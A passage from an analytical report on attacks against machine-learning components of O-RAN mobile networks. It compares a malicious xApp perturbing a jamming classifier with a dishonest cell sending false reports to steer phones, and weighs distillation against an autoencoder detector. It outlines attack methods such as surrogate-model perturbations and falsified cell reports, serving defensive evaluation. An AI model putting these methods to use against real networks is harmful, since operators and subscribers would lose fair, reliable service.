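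The whole decision loop took 546 milliseconds with spectrograms and 56 milliseconds with measurements, both within the one-second limit for an xApp. But the classifier that used measurements needed 15 successive sets of them. If it collected them every 0.5 to 1 second, as the researchers did for their dataset, its input covered 7 to 15 seconds, so it could be slow to detect that jamming had started.

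Distillation restored both throughput and accuracy to about their levels without an attack. Adversarial training did worse, but the comparison was hardly fair, because the researchers trained that network on perturbations of size 0.02 and tested it on perturbations of up to 0.1. They do not say whether they recomputed the attacks for the distilled network. If they reused perturbations designed for the original network, the malicious xApp's attack was not adapted to the defence.

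The word "testbed" can mislead, because part of the setup may be simulated. According to *Rogue Cell*, an earlier attack on an interference classifier, *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), was run on an O-RAN testbed. But Chiejina and colleagues, who include three of the 2023 paper's authors, say that the cellular network in that paper was a MATLAB simulation.

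### False reports from a cell

*Rogue Cell* studies an attacker with less access and a financial motive. Several companies may run cells in the same O-RAN network, and a company may earn money for each phone its cells serve. The attacker's cell reports better service than it can offer so that the controller sends it more phones.

The controller decides in stages. One xApp stores the reports from the cells, and another checks every 10 milliseconds for phones with poor service. For each of these phones, a third xApp forecasts the quality that neighbouring cells would provide, and the traffic-steering xApp uses the forecasts to choose a cell. The dishonest cell can change only its own reports, not the database or the model. It designs the perturbations on a surrogate of the forecasting model, and the attack requires knowing which steering method the network uses.

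The researchers ran the official open-source O-RAN controller and connected it to a simulator with six cells and 50 moving phones. In each attack run, the phones started from the same positions as in a run without an attack. The table shows the average number of phones on the cells that the attacks affected most.

| Cell | One dishonest cell: before | One dishonest cell: during | Two dishonest cells: before | Two dishonest cells: during |
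|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 5 (dishonest in both) | 4.27 | 10.61 | 4.56 | 11.21 |
| Cell 1 (dishonest in the second) | 8.14 | 8.81 | 8.97 | 13.83 |
| Cell 6 (honest) | 14.34 | 8.21 | 14.34 | 7.23 |

The paper reports a 248.5% gain for a single attacker, but 10.61 is 248.5% of 4.27, so the increase was 148.5%. Two dishonest cells together served half of the phones, up from 27%. The size of the effect probably depends on the layout, because cell 3 served an average of 14 phones in one attack-free run and 7 in the other. The researchers did not measure how much throughput the diverted phones lost.

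The defence is a detector that learns what normal reports look like. For each cell, an autoencoder compresses 11 measurements over time into a short code. A second autoencoder reconstructs the original measurements from this code and the average of the other cells' codes. If the reconstruction is poor, the detector flags the report. A false report can look normal for one cell but be inconsistent with the rest of the network.

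The detector caught every attack in the test. Its accuracy was 99.2%, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that attacks made up about 18% of the test reports and that the false alarm rate was about 1%. By the same calculation, isolation forest, a standard method of finding outliers, had a false alarm rate of about 20%. If only one report in 1,000 were an attack, about 9% of the new detector's alarms would be correct.

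It is less clear whether the information from other cells helps. The figures for an ordinary autoencoder imply that about half the test reports were attacks, although the paper says that all the methods used the same test set. The figures for the version without the second autoencoder would require more alarms than there were reports, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

The researchers also tried judging several reports together, by majority or by requiring all of them to look suspicious. This removed the false alarms from the test but no longer guaranteed that the detector caught every attack. They designed the attack to fool only the forecasting model, so they did not test an attack that also keeps the cell's reports easy to reconstruct.

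### Why the two results cannot be ranked

Distillation restored the share of correct decisions the xApp makes under attack to 96% or more. The detector's 99.2% accuracy instead measures how often a separate program correctly identifies whether a report is false, and the controller still has to respond to the false ones.

| | Jamming detection | Traffic steering |
|---|---|---|
| Radio network | Real transmissions in a laboratory | Simulated |
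| O-RAN controller | Simplified, built by the researchers | Official open-source software |
| Attacker | Malicious xApp | Dishonest cell |
| Access | Can change the database and knows the whole model | Can change only its own reports and builds a surrogate |
| Harm without a defence | Accuracy fell to 0% and 3.7%, and throughput fell | Phones on the attacker's cell rose from 4.27 to 10.61 |
| Defence | Distillation | Autoencoder-based detector |
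| Result with the defence | Accuracy of 96% and 98.3%, throughput near normal | Every attack flagged, with about 1% false alarms |
| Not measured | Attacks known to target the distilled model | Phones or throughput after an alarm |

The two attacks also need different remedies. The malicious xApp altered data that had reached the controller intact, so denying it permission to write to that part of the database would stop the attack without hardening or detection. Permissions would not help against the cell that sends false reports, because the network needs that cell's reports. Hardening the forecasting model might not help much either, since even an accurate model would forecast good service from a cell that falsely reports spare capacity. Comparing the cell's reports with those of other cells is a more natural defence.

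Hardening can still be useful for related tasks. *Rogue Cell* describes earlier work on a learning system that decides which cell each phone should use. Projected gradient descent attacks cut the system's coverage by up to 50%, and jamming cut it by up to 25%. Adversarial training and another form of robust training both made the system more resistant. A fair comparison of hardening and detection would test both on this system, give the attacker the same access each time, and measure the service phones receive after the defence has acted.

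### How likely such attacks are

Researchers carried out all these attacks on their own equipment, recordings or simulations. None of the studies documents an attack by anyone else on a learned component of a working network, but they are not surveys of incidents, so this does not show that such attacks have never happened. Some attacks could also go unnoticed because their effects, such as an unfair share of phones, could pass for an ordinary change in traffic.

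There is better evidence that attackers would have the opportunity. *Rogue Cell* points out that four British mobile operators share the same indoor cells, and that Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica Deutschland agreed to share thousands of sites. An operator in such an arrangement could profit from false reports, but its partners know who it is, and an audit could compare its claims with the service that phones received. *Rogue Cell* adds that an outsider could carry out the same attack by tampering with a cell's equipment before delivery.

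An outsider who only wants to disrupt a network has less reason to use a crafted waveform than ordinary jamming, which needs no surrogate model or knowledge of the channel. A crafted waveform is more attractive to an attacker who wants to save power or leave other communication intact. Its most practical use over the air is to disguise the attacker's own transmissions. For a mobile network, false data from a trusted source seems the more plausible threat. None of this shows what share of inputs attackers would perturb, so an operator who chooses a defence by its expected loss must guess this share or prepare for a range.

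### What official guidance covers

The security group of the O-RAN Alliance, which writes the O-RAN specifications, has studied threats to the faster controller and its xApps. According to Chiejina and colleagues, its list includes altered training or test data, stolen or modified models, malicious xApps and leaks from the controller's database. It also includes xApps that make conflicting decisions or use up shared computing resources, which could happen without an attacker. *Rogue Cell* describes its attack using a scheme from NIST, the American standards institute, that separates the attacker's capabilities from the weakness exploited and the harm caused. Such lists and schemes help a designer decide what to test, but they do not settle whether to harden a model or monitor it.

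In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) survey network controllers that learn from rewards. They argue that operators should test a controller before deployment, and that one trained in simulation also needs monitoring while it runs and a way to roll back to an earlier version. They relate robustness to attacks and checks during operation to the O-RAN Alliance's machine learning specifications, and to standards from 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, and ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute. They also describe a route to certification through O-RAN's testing centres.

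Rolling back helps when an update has damaged the model or an attacker has poisoned it. It would not have helped in either O-RAN study, because the attacker had corrupted the inputs and an earlier version would have received the same false data. A useful fallback has to use different data. For traffic steering, the controller could connect each phone to the cell whose signal it receives most strongly, an older method that *Rogue Cell* also describes. Phones measure signal strength themselves, and honest cells would pass on the measurements from the phones they serve. The network would lose some of the benefit of forecasting, but the dishonest cell could no longer attract those phones just by changing its own reports.
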